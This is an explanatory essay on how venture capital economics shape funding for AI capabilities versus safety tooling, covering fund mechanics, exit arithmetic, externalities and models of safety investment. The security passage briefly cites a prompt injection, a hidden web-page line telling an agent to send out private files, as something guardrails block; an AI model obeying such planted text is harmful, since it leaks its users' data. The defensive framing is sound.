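# How investors' choices shape which AI capabilities get built and which safety tools get funded

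## How investors choose what to fund, and what counts as safety tooling

Venture capital (VC) is money that a fund invests in young private companies in return for shares, which the fund expects to sell at a profit within about ten years. It pays for much of the AI industry. AI companies accounted for 82.7% of the value of US venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, according to the quarterly monitor of NVCA (2026), the US venture capital trade association. VC funds companies that make coding assistants, chatbots and chips, as well as companies that sell safety tooling, meaning products and services that measure, explain, monitor, restrict or protect AI systems. Fund managers choose among these companies with later share sales in mind, and their choices affect which products reach customers. Whether those choices explain why safety tools are scarce depends in part on how a fund makes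 its money.

### How a venture fund works

Most of the money in a venture fund comes from outside investors, such as pension funds, university endowments, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. These "limited partners" have limited liability and take no part in daily decisions. The "general partner", in practice the venture firm, picks the companies and often sits on their boards. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a legal guide, puts the common term of a fund at ten years or more. The firm collects the money in instalments, mostly during the first three to five years, and uses the remaining years to build up the companies and find buyers for the fund's shares.

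In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, economists Lerner and Nanda (2020) find it puzzling that this term is so uniform, since a social media app and a biotechnology project mature at very different speeds. They suspect that lawyers copied it from other kinds of partnership, and that limited partners have resisted longer terms for fear of paying fees to a poor manager for decades.

Those fees are often 1.5% to 2.5% of the fund each year. The firm also takes a share of the profits, typically 20%. In an example from NVCA's annual yearbook (2026), a fund turns $100 million into $300 million, of which the firm keeps about $40 million and the limited partners receive about $260 million. The annual fee is smaller, but the firm collects it whether or not any company succeeds. Metrick and Yasuda, cited by Lerner and Nanda, estimate that almost two-thirds of venture firms' income comes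 from fees. A firm therefore has a reason to raise a bigger fund even if returns suffer a little.

Startups raise money in rounds. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes the usual order for AI companies. Seed money pays for a prototype and a test of whether anyone wants it, Series A pays for a larger team and the search for customers, and Series B and later rounds pay for expansion. NVCA puts the median valuation of American startups in 2025 at $16 million before a seed round, $49 million before Series A and $147 million before Series B. Each round creates new shares, so earlier investors own a smaller part of the company unless they buy more. An investor who puts $10 million into a company worth $40 million before the deal holds 20% of it. If two later rounds each sell 15% of the company to new investors, that stake falls to about 14.5%.

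An exit is the event that lets investors turn their shares into cash. In 2025, 1,396 of the 1,463 American exits were acquisitions. Only 49 were stock market listings, but they accounted for almost half of the total exit value. The median company that listed had raised its first venture money nearly eight years earlier, which leaves little spare time in a ten-year fund.

Most of a fund's profit also comes from a few investments. Lerner and Nanda note that more than half of investments fail even at the most successful firms. According to NVCA, the best one to three investments in a typical successful fund may return more than all the rest combined. Managers who know this prefer companies that could become enormous to companies that will probably do fairly well.

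### Why the size of an exit matters so much

The total exit value a fund needs is its size times its target return multiple, divided by the share of each company it owns at exit. For example, a $500 million fund that aims to return three times its money has to collect $1.5 billion. If it owns 15% of each company at exit, its exits must total $10 billion.

Suppose a $500 million fund owns 15% of a company that makes AI testing software, and a larger software firm buys the company for $250 million. The founders would be delighted, but the fund would receive only $37.5 million, or 7.5% of its own size, and would need forty such sales to reach its target. A $50 million fund with the same stake would receive 75% of its size and need only four such sales.

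| Price of the company at exit | Proceeds from a 15% stake | Multiple of a $50 million fund | Multiple of a $500 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $37.5 million | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| $1 billion | $150 million | 3 | 0.3 |
| $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 30 | 3 |

The 15% stake is a generous assumption. In *The Myth of the VC Power Law*, Nada (2026) reviewed a decade of stock market filings and found that an investor who led the Series A round and kept buying typically held 8% to 10% at listing. At 10%, the large fund needs exits of $15 billion before fees. The small fund may also do worse than the table shows, because it often cannot afford to maintain its stake in later rounds. With a 5% stake, it would get $12.5 million from the $250 million sale, a quarter of the fund's size.

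Large funds can make up some of the difference by buying bigger stakes in more companies. *How to Align Founder and VC Incentives*, by the venture investor Tunguz, compares a $50 million fund that owns 10% of each of 20 companies, half of which fail, with a $500 million fund that owns 25% of each of 50 companies, 70% of which fail. The successful companies then have to sell for an average of $150 million each in the small fund and $400 million each in the large one. The large fund is ten times the size but needs an average sale price less than three times as high. Even so, the $250 million sale exceeds the average the small fund needs and falls short of the average the large fund needs.

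Exits of about that size are typical. Nada counts 1,495 American exits between $100 million and $1 billion from 2016 to 2025, worth about $227 million each on average. Only 27 exits exceeded $10 billion, but they made up 45% of the value of all exits above $100 million. Nada's firm, ACME, keeps its own funds small and has an interest in showing that small funds have the advantage, but the counts don't depend on that conclusion. If anything, they make the ordinary startup's exit look larger than it is, because they leave out exits below $100 million. According to NVCA, the median disclosed acquisition price stayed between $50 million and $70 million in every year from 2017 to 2021, and by 2025 fewer than one in seven acquirers disclosed a price.

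A large fund therefore has a reason to turn down a product it expects to succeed. A two-in-three chance of the $250 million sale is worth about $25 million to the fund in the example. A one-in-fifty chance of owning 15% of a $50 billion company is worth $150 million. Outcomes this large do occur. SpaceX announced in 2026 that it would buy Cursor, a four-year-old coding startup, for $60 billion, according to the second-quarter review by PitchBook (2026), a data firm. At that price, a 15% stake would repay a $500 million fund eighteen times over. Testing software for hospital chatbots has perhaps a few hundred possible buyers, so even a very good product offers no comparable return. Investors sum this up as "your fund size is your strategy", a saying that Neumann, in *Why Do VCs Care About Ownership?*, traces through one fund manager, Charles Hudson, to another, Mike Maples.

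### Theses, market maps and corporate investors

A fund uses exit arithmetic to work out how big a company must become, and an investment thesis to decide where to look for one. The thesis is a written or stated belief about which kinds of company will become valuable and why. In thesis investing, the firm starts with this belief and searches for companies that fit it, instead of judging whatever founders pitch. A firm convinced that AI agents will take over customer service will seek out startups that build such agents. It may never meet a startup that tests them unless someone at the firm has also thought about what buyers of agents will need next. Not every decision starts from a thesis, however. In a survey of 885 venture capitalists, the founding team counted for more than the product.

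A market map is a chart, usually made by an investor or an analyst, that sorts companies into product categories. It saves time, but the categories can also influence what investors fund. An investor who sees many companies in one category may conclude that the market is full. An empty category is harder to interpret because it could mean an opportunity or a lack of demand. A company that fits no category has to explain what its product is before it can persuade anyone of its value.

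When investors hold different beliefs, a promising company that one firm overlooks can still get funding from another. That is less likely when they share a thesis, and there are signs that they do. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026), citing the industry's own quarterly data, reports that venture capital has entered an "era of consensus deals", with large funds investing heavily in the same few companies. NVCA describes AI as an "overdominant thesis" in 2025. But the makers of safety tools are AI companies too, so agreement on AI hurts them only if investors also agree on which AI products matter.

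Corporate venture capital comes from operating companies, which put 82% of their venture money into AI in 2025, according to NVCA. These companies may want strategic benefits as well as profit. A cloud provider that invests in an AI laboratory, for instance, may get much of the money back as payment for computing power. Strategic motives narrow the choice toward products that increase sales of what the parent company already sells, or that it might want to own. They can also lead a company to fund startups that a large venture fund would decline. A security vendor looking for an acquisition may back a guardrail startup, because it does not need the startup to become worth $10 billion.

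According to figures that Lerner and Nanda cite, corporate investors lost 4% a year between 1993 and 2013, while American venture funds earned nearly 30%. They also cite a more optimistic study.

### A narrow band of technologies and a small group of investors

Lerner and Nanda's main argument is that a fund that must sell within a decade wants businesses whose prospects are very uncertain at the start but become clear quickly and cheaply. Software fits well because engineers build it from proven parts, customers react soon, and an investor can stop after one small cheque. A new battery material is a poor fit because, even when it works in the laboratory, nobody knows what it will cost to make in quantity, so nobody can forecast demand. Biotechnology takes just as long but remains popular because drug trials and reimbursement rules let investors estimate what a drug will be worth if it passes.

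The evidence is mostly about outcomes. Between 1991 and 2019, venture investments in software returned 24% a year before fees, against 17% for hardware, 13% for healthcare and 2% for clean technology. Venture-backed firms' patents are also concentrated in fewer areas than other firms' patents. The ten most common patent classes covered 48% of the patents that venture-backed firms filed from 2008 to 2017, twice the share among other firms. In the early 1970s, the venture firm Charles River Ventures backed birth control for dogs and turnkey pig farms; by 2019, about 90% of its portfolio was information technology.

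These figures show that venture capital is concentrated. They are weaker evidence that good projects went without money, since clean technology would also show low returns if its companies had simply been bad investments. Lerner and Nanda, who call their discussion speculative, grant that the pattern may suit the funds and their backers well. They worry that technologies with broad benefits to society may go unfunded because a fund cannot turn those benefits into an exit.

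They also argue that few people choose what gets funded. Of 985 venture investors active in the United States in 2018, the top 50 had raised half of the capital over the previous five years. These firms also influence deals they aren't part of, because a small fund usually cannot finance a startup all the way to a sale and has to consider at the seed stage whether a larger firm will want the Series B. The $50 million fund in the example would be content with a $250 million acquisition, but the company may need another $30 million before then, and the investor who can supply it judges the deal by the returns a much bigger fund needs.

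Venture fundraising has become more concentrated since they wrote. According to NVCA, funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1% of new US venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, though they were only 6% of the funds that finished raising money. PitchBook found that three firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, together raised 48.1% of the total in the first half of the year. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that large funds also held 58.7% of uninvested capital in 2025, up from 39.9% a decade earlier.

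The claim about quick and cheap learning has held up less well. Investors had put $124.3 billion into Anthropic, the AI laboratory, by mid-2026, far more than a small first investment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the company has since listed on the stock market at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Investors seem willing to set aside their usual rules when the potential return is large enough. Most safety tools offer no such return, so the narrow band probably still applies to them. Testing software falls well within it, but a company that must first do years of research into how models work is more like the battery maker.

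### What counts as safety tooling

Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do, how reliably it works and whether it behaves dangerously. Braintrust, for example, sells a platform that lets a company test its chatbot on a stored set of questions, score the answers and see whether a recent change made them worse.

Interpretability means working out why a model behaves as it does from its internal workings. In 2024, the startup Goodfire released Ember, an interpretability product that let developers search an openly available model for the internal patterns that correspond to a concept, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

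AI security protects AI systems, and the organisations that use them, from attacks, data leaks and harmful actions by AI agents. Lakera Guard, for example, screens the text going into and out of a model for problems including planted instructions, such as a line hidden in a web page that tells an agent to send out private files. Software like this, which checks a system while it runs and blocks whatever breaks a rule, is called a guardrail. AI assurance is a related service in which an independent party checks and certifies that a system meets stated requirements. Buyers pay for it partly to convince others that the system meets those requirements, much as a company pays for an audit.

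Tools in all these categories also differ in who benefits, and this difference probably matters more for sales. Some tools help the customer's own product work. A bank that tests its chatbot for wrong answers about overdraft fees avoids complaints and refunds, can see the saving, and will pay for the test. Other tools mainly protect outsiders. A test of whether a model would help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen benefits people who may never deal with the model's developer. Economists call a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality. Here it limits appropriability, the share of a product's value that its maker can collect as revenue. The developer will pay for the benefit to its own reputation or legal safety, but nobody charges the public for the rest.

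The same technology can be used for quality control or to protect outsiders. A platform that scores answers about overdrafts could score answers about pathogens with different questions. Money invested in "evaluation" is a poor guide to how well outsiders are protected, because a well-funded evaluation company may sell only quality control. Security products serve the customer's own interest more directly, since a data leak hurts the company that suffers it, although a hijacked agent can also harm others.

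Tools for outsiders also tend to have a thin market, with so few buyers and sellers that prices, standards and specialist suppliers barely develop. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an independent group that tests those models for dangerous abilities may lose a large part of its market if it loses one customer.

### Three explanations for scarce safety tools

One explanation is investor neglect, meaning that customers would pay for more safety tools but funds fail to back the companies that would make them. If investors have overlooked the field, the first funds to notice it should earn unusually good returns until others follow. If exits are too small to be worthwhile for large funds, small funds should still back seed rounds, but healthy companies should get stuck at Series B.

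According to the weak-demand explanation, investors have judged the market correctly. Customers like the idea of safety but buy little of it, either because the benefit goes to outsiders or because they expect no trouble. More capital would then produce more startups competing for the same few contracts.

The third possibility is that AI laboratories build their tests and monitors themselves and give some of them away, since they have the researchers, the computing power and full access to their own models. The market for safety tools could then be small even if laboratories do a large amount of safety work. That work would not be independent, however, because each laboratory would be evaluating its own model.

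| Explanation | Funding of startups | Sales | What happens when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor neglect | Companies with growing revenue struggle to raise money | Strong wherever a product exists | New capital leads to lasting growth without any new law or incident |
| Weak demand | Money is available but companies use it up, or move to other products | Slow, and mostly for tools that improve the buyer's own product | Sales jump when a law, an insurer or a costly failure forces the purchase |
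| In-house provision | Investors shy away from products that laboratories could copy | Mostly to companies that do not train their own models | Startups lose business when a laboratory builds or releases a similar tool |

A low funding total is consistent with every explanation in the table, so it cannot show which one is right. Acquisitions are nearly as ambiguous. When a laboratory buys a testing company, the price shows that somebody valued the product, which is evidence against weak demand, but other customers may no longer be able to buy it. Cases where only one condition changes are more informative, such as when a grant-maker supplies capital to a field whose customers have not changed. Different categories may also have different explanations. Companies have their own reasons to buy security tools, whereas interpretability work depends on access to a model's internals, which laboratories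 with closed models can withhold.

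## What economic models predict about investment in safety

A company deciding how much to spend on safety compares the cost of a protective measure with the losses it would prevent. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb turned this comparison into a model that security economists still use. Suppose a bank faces a 10% chance each year of a data breach that would cost it $10 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. Security spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The bank should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

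In one version of the model, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach and the second $100,000 reduces it to a third of its original level. The bank's best choice is to spend about $216,000, which lowers the chance of a breach to 3.2%, and accept the remaining risk. For two broad families of formulas relating spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. A company that leaves some risk in place may therefore be spending the right amount, and a modest market for security tools doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake.

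### Who gains from safety, and who can charge for it

The bank in this example counts only its own losses. Suppose the same breach also costs its customers $10 million in fraud and wasted time, which the bank does not have to repay. Spending about $347,000 on security would then minimise the total cost to the bank and its customers, but the bank spends $131,000 less than that. This shortfall is the effect of an externality, and it grows as more of the harm falls on outsiders. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by Ross Anderson, repeats an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer users might happily pay $100 for software that protects them from viruses, but they are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using their machines to attack Amazon.

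The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. For example, a chatbot that leaves a million users slightly worse informed may never cost its maker anything, whereas one that gives a customer the wrong refund causes a complaint the next day.

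The maker of a safety tool can charge only the buyer, and competition will probably leave it with much less than the tool is worth even to that buyer. Anderson points out that software costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, so pure price competition drives revenue down toward the cost of a copy. A startup might spend $2 million on a set of tests for customer-service agents, then face a rival that has similar tests and will accept any price above the cost of running them. Publishing the tests lets customers check their quality, but it also lets rivals and AI laboratories copy them. If the startup keeps them secret, customers have to trust that they are good.

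### Buyers who cannot tell a good tool from a bad one

The economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars in 1970 to show that trust is a weak basis for a market. In Anderson's version, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the "lemons", are worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price nobody will sell a good car. Once buyers notice that only lemons are for sale, the price falls to $1,000, and good cars disappear from the market even though some people would pay $3,000 for one.

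Anderson argued that bad security products drive out good ones, even where vendors compete, because buyers cannot tell them apart. The same argument applies to guardrails. One guardrail may block 95% of planted instructions and another 60%, but they can look identical in a demonstration for which the vendor has picked the attacks. If customers pay the same for both, the better vendor cannot recover what it spent on research. An investor who judges that vendor by its poor sales will wrongly conclude that there is little demand for safety, although customers would have paid for quality they could recognise.

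Managers who can't judge quality often buy from a well-known supplier, sometimes even when they know the product is second-rate, because choosing a big name is unlikely to get them fired. That gives a startup with a good product a reason to sell itself to a vendor that customers already trust.

A reply to Anderson, *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), argues that sellers of security products know as little about their quality as buyers do, which makes the field a market for "silver bullets" rather than lemons. It cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much they spent or how many incidents they had. The post concedes that this doesn't settle the dispute, since the survey shows only that buyers can't judge quality. The difference matters because an independent test or a guarantee can reveal quality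 that sellers already know, but if nobody knows it, someone first has to work out how to measure it. Guardrails are probably closer to the lemons case, because a vendor can count how many attacks get through, while tools that look for hidden aims inside a model are probably closer to silver bullets.

Independent testing can also go wrong when the company being tested pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for rating secure computer systems, the government evaluated products it planned to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor hires and pays the evaluator. Anderson argues that vendors therefore look for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions, and he reports that the scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen disputed cases he had worked on. His sample is small and he is a critic of the scheme, but AI companies that choose and pay their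 own auditors have the same incentive.

### Why innovation follows large markets and existing knowledge

Externalities and poor information reduce the reward for making safety tools. Economists who study directed technical change, or why inventors improve some technologies and not others, examine how far this shifts innovation toward other products. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) models two technologies and a fixed number of scientists, who work on whichever pays better. The reward is larger for a technology with more users and a higher markup, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of production. Existing knowledge also matters because past advances in a field make the next one easier, which Acemoglu calls path dependence.

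He applies the model to automation, health care and energy, where he finds suggestive evidence of large distortions. He doesn't apply it to AI safety, but the parallel is easy to draw. Let one technology make AI systems more capable and the other make them safer, with equal markups, and suppose that only the capability technology harms outsiders. His result then reduces to:

socially best ratio ÷ market ratio = (1 − τ)^(σ/(1 − δσ))

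In the model, τ is the harm to outsiders relative to what capability technology adds to output, σ is how easily the economy can substitute between capability and safety technology, and δ is the strength of path dependence. With τ = 0.2, σ = 1.5 and no path dependence, the best ratio of the level of capability technology to that of safety technology is 72% of the ratio the market produces. With δ = 0.3, it is only 54%. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how path dependence widens the gap that a modest externality creates between the two ratios. If δ is larger than 1/σ, the economy tends toward a state in which only one of the technologies advances.

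Markups can have the same effect without any externality. Acemoglu's evidence suggests that treatments for advanced disease carry higher markups than prevention, which draws research toward those treatments. A safety tool that prevents accidents resembles preventive medicine because the customer pays to avoid harm before it occurs.

The predictions depend on whether safety tools compete with capabilities, which is measured by σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is above 1, a bigger market for one technology attracts research to it. When σ is below 1, the economy needs both technologies together, so growth in one makes the other scarcer and more valuable. For example, a hospital that cannot let an AI agent handle prescriptions until it has software to monitor the agent will want more monitoring as agents improve. If σ is below 1, investment in capabilities should eventually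 draw money into the safety tools that customers need before they can use the product, but not into tests they can skip.

Published research gives some idea of AI companies' safety priorities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities. The companies' papers concentrated increasingly on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of them dealt with high-stakes matters in deployment, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm done by a product it is selling.

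Their figures support this only in part. Universities, which have no product to protect, gave these matters just 6%, and a shortage of data on how people use AI may explain why the figure was low for both universities and companies. Safety and reliability made up about 18% of the companies' papers (383 of 2,157) and 13% of the universities' (795 of 6,104). So the companies did not neglect safety research as a whole, although they may have preferred the kind that improves a product before launch. Paper counts also exclude any research the companies did not publish.

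### Tsoy's model: one provider and many customers

Many AI companies build products on a model that another company trained. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much the model's provider and the companies that use it will each spend on safety. In the paper's example, competing travel agencies rent a language model for their customer-service chatbots. The model cuts their costs, but it sometimes makes an expensive mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting examples and training the model on them. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's training helps only that agency. The agencies pay for accidents, so the provider gains from safety only if it can charge more for a safer model.

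The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the game backward from the last stage because the players consider later stages when making earlier choices. The order of events matters because the provider has already spent its money by the time bargaining starts, and the firms don't have to reimburse it. The fee gives the provider a share of what a firm gains from using the model.

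In the third stage, every firm follows the rule

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k* is the number of safety training examples the firm pays for. The firm's target, k_m, is the total number it would choose if the provider did nothing useful. This target rises with the cost of accidents and the size of the market, and falls with the price of examples. The formula for accident costs is mathematically identical to one that Gordon and Loeb used for breaches, so k_m corresponds to the point at which the bank stops spending.

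The amount of training the provider does is n, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how well that training carries over to the firms' own business. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred general examples from the provider help a travel agency as much as ten of its own. The "max" is there because a firm can't do a negative amount of training.

Under this rule, firms substitute the provider's safety work for their own. If the provider adds the equivalent of one unit, each firm cuts one unit, and total safety stays the same until the firms are doing no safety work themselves.

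### A worked example with ten firms

Suppose ten firms (m = 10) each have a target of 8 and pay a flat subscription. One training example costs one unit of money no matter who collects it, ρ is 0.5, and the provider's bargaining power φ is 0.5, so the provider receives half of each firm's gain.

Each additional example from the provider saves each of the ten firms 1/(2√n) units, or 5/√n in total. The provider receives half of this, 2.5/√n, in higher fees. It adds examples until that amount falls to 1, the cost of an example, at n = 6.25. The provider and firms together gain the whole saving, so the best choice for the group is to continue until 5/√n equals 1, at n = 25. Tsoy's general formulas give the same answers. With equal unit costs, the provider chooses (mφρ)^(1/(1−ρ)), which is (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 6.25. The best joint choice omits the bargaining power, φ, which gives (10 × 0.5)² =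 25. Both formulas hold only while √n is below the firms' target of 8, as it is here.

Even an untrained model is slightly safe, which Tsoy represents as one free example. He counts this example in n to keep the formulas short, so the provider pays for only n − 1 examples.

| | Provider's own choice | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's training, n | 6.25 | 25 |
| Examples the provider pays for | 5.25 | 24 |
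| Value of the provider's training to each firm, √n | 2.5 | 5 |
| Each firm's own training | 5.5 | 3 |
| All ten firms' own training | 55 | 30 |
| Total spending | 60.25 | 54 |
| Effective safety of each product | 8 | 8 |

The products are equally safe in both columns, but the group loses money because ten firms each repeat work that the provider could have done once. Moving to the joint optimum would cost the provider 18.75 units and save the firms 25. The provider would collect only half of that saving, 12.5 units, and end up 6.25 worse off. The firms would gladly promise to cover the difference, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once the work was finished, and the model includes no way for them to commit to it beforehand.

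In this example, the amount of safety training the provider does depends heavily on how many firms it serves. With four or fewer, it does none, because half of what those firms save is less than the cost of one example. With more than 32, and their target still at 8, the provider does so much that the firms stop doing any themselves. Having few customers therefore discourages shared safety work even when all of them want it.

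The type of fee also matters. A charge per token (a short piece of text) adds to a firm's costs each time it uses the model, which leaves less for the provider to collect. If the firms' products are moderately similar, at 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, the provider stops at about 4.1 instead of 6.25.

The joint optimum in the table takes the firms' target of 8 as given, but competition has already pushed that target up. When one travel agency has fewer accidents, its costs fall and it wins sales from the others. The agency counts those sales as a gain, although they add little to the industry's profits. If products are at 0.5 on the similarity scale and accident costs halve whenever safety training doubles, the industry's combined profit would be highest at an effective safety of about 4.3. Including the benefit to consumers from cheaper products raises the best level to about 7.7. This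 figure does not count any harm that accidents do to consumers.

Tsoy's result is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about a race. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Anderson similarly argued that when an early lead locks in software customers, it is perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". In Tsoy's model, safety training never causes delays or makes the product less useful, and no firm can drive the others out of business. His result seems more plausible for travel agencies with established rivals than for laboratories that compete to release the most capable model.

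### When weak rules make products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers safety, but it may have little effect. A rule that requires each product to reach a level of 6 changes nothing, since the firms already reach 8. A rule that requires 10 makes each firm add two units, while the provider stays at 6.25. Requiring the provider to reach 25 would save the group 6.25 units but leave the products as safe as before, because the firms would cut their own work. Only a requirement above 64 for the provider would make the products safer, but it might drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

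Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a more worrying result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their model has one developer of a general-purpose system and one specialist who adapts it, say for hospitals. The developer first chooses how much to raise safety, and the specialist can then raise it further. Revenue increases with the final safety level. In their simplest example, revenue equals that level, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

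If the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety. Final safety is 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator then requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, which is below the existing level, the developer can add nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the standard. The specialist has to add all 0.49 itself, at a cost of 0.2401, and stays in business because its half of the revenue is 0.245. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

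A weaker standard reduces safety further, since by the same arithmetic a floor of 0.38 lowers it from 0.50 to 0.38. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer earns more by doing its share, and the floor has no effect. These figures assume an equal revenue split. When Laufer and colleagues let the two parties bargain over the split under the 0.49 floor, safety again ends up at 0.49, the developer gets 88% of the revenue, and the specialist makes no profit.

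Standards for both parties work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each earns 0.25, more than without any rule. They would not reach this outcome by agreement, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

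The two models disagree because their customers respond differently when a supplier cuts back. Tsoy's firms always top up to their target, so the provider can already rely on them, and a weak standard gives it no new opportunity to cut back. In the other model, without a standard, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a cut by the developer makes the final product less safe and reduces everyone's revenue. A weak standard removes that penalty because the specialist then has to fill the gap. Neither paper tests its assumption on data. Real customers probably include both kinds. A large bank with its own testing team may top up, while a small clinic that buys a chatbot may not know that its supplier has cut back.

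If companies that deploy AI have to make up for their suppliers' neglect of safety, they will need tests and guardrails, and some will buy them. A weak rule could therefore increase sales of safety tools while making products less safe. Anderson found something similar with cash-machine fraud. American banks, which had to prove that a customer's complaint was wrong, spent less on security than European banks yet suffered much less fraud.

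### When safety pays for itself

The case for private investment in safety is strongest when customers refuse to buy AI products they consider unsafe. Suppose a startup sells a claims-handling agent to ten insurers for $200,000 a year each, and thorough testing would cost $500,000 a year. If the test results persuade five more insurers to sign, the startup gains $1 million in annual revenue, and testing pays for itself even if it never prevents an accident. Three more insurers would be enough if serving them costs little.

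Laufer and colleagues build this assumption into their model, which is why both parties invest in safety without a regulator. They also consider a case in which work on safety makes it cheaper to improve performance. In that case, when both parties face a standard, both exceed it. Coding tools are a plausible example, because a test that catches an agent deleting the wrong files also helps its developers improve the agent.

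This argument holds only if customers can tell safer products from less safe ones, which brings back the problem of lemons. A certificate may persuade them even if it means nothing. Anderson suspected that vendors were keenest on Common Criteria certificates for products meant to shift liability, satisfy a formal requirement or impress naive users. Some of the gain may also go to competitors, because a careful startup makes insurers more comfortable with AI agents in general. A scandal at a careless startup can also scare insurers away from all AI agents.

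Even where the argument holds, it applies only to risks that customers care about. Adoption should therefore provide strong support for quality testing and security but almost none for research on dangerous capabilities.

### What a model without investors or catastrophes leaves open

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. His formula describes accidents that happen often enough for more training data to reduce them predictably, and a disaster that has never happened provides no such data. The company's owners would also bear little of the loss from a catastrophe. If a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Its owners can lose no more than the company, an expected loss of $10 million a year, so even a law that made them pay for everything would leave them facing 1% of the expected harm.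 Competition between customers, which keeps ordinary safety fairly high in Tsoy's model, would do little to reduce this kind of risk.

The model also contains no investors. The provider and the firms have as much money as they need and make every safety investment that is profitable for them. They still waste 6.25 units in the worked example, so spending on safety can be inefficient even if no venture fund makes a mistake. The model has no independent makers of safety tools either, but its arithmetic suggests that one might lose money. If a startup offered to do the work the provider leaves undone for the same ten firms, with the same bargaining power, it would spend 18.75 units and collect 12.5. An investor would be right to turn it down, even though the work is worth 25 units to its customers. The startup could survive only if the firms signed contracts before it did the work.

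A startup whose customers sign in advance may still fail to get funding. It may be profitable but too small for a large fund, or it may need more years than investors will wait. A model that assumes money is always available can't show how often that happens, or whether investors who press a provider to grow quickly make it spend less on safety than the 5.25 units it would choose for its own profit.

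## What investors say: surveys, published theses and market maps

Investors may not fund a safety company that would be profitable but small, and their accounts of how they choose suggest some reasons. Researchers have surveyed venture capitalists about their criteria, and venture firms publish essays and market maps about the products they expect to matter. Investors have reasons to present themselves well in both, so their statements need checking against their investments.

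### How venture capitalists say they choose

For *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019), Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. They emailed business school alumni, members of NVCA and people listed in a commercial database, and asked up to 71 questions. More than a third of the alumni of Chicago's business school replied, compared with 4% of the people in the database. Participating firms managed 63% of American venture assets. The sample excludes corporate investors and probably leans toward successful firms, since investors who have failed are less likely to answer.

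One question asked which factors matter when choosing a company.

| Factor | Firms that called it important | Firms that ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 95% | 47% |
| Business model | 83% | 10% |
| Product | 74% | 13% |
| Market | 68% | 8% |
| Valuation | 56% | 1% |
| Fit with the fund | 50% | 14% |
| Investor's ability to add value | 46% | 2% |
| Industry | 31% | 6% |

More investors ranked the team first than ranked any of four business factors first: business model, product, market or industry (37% combined). But among health care investors, 55% put one of those four factors first and only 32% the team.

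Investors who mainly back teams influence technology less directly than their theses suggest, because they follow talented founders, who decide what to build. A respected researcher who leaves an AI lab to start an interpretability company might raise money even from investors who doubt that the product has many customers. The survey's list of factors did not include harm to people outside the deal, so the survey can't show how investors would have ranked it.

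These answers predate the boom in generative AI (which produces text, images or code), so investors in that field may weigh the factors differently.

The survey also shows where a thesis could matter. Only 28% of deals came from the investor's own search, and 10% from founders who approached the firm without an introduction. Most of the rest came through professional contacts, other investors and companies already in the portfolio. For each investment, the average firm considered about 100 companies, met the managers of 28, discussed 10 among the partners and investigated 5 in detail. A startup in an unfamiliar category is probably most at risk at the first cut, when the firm rejects about 70 companies without meeting their managers.

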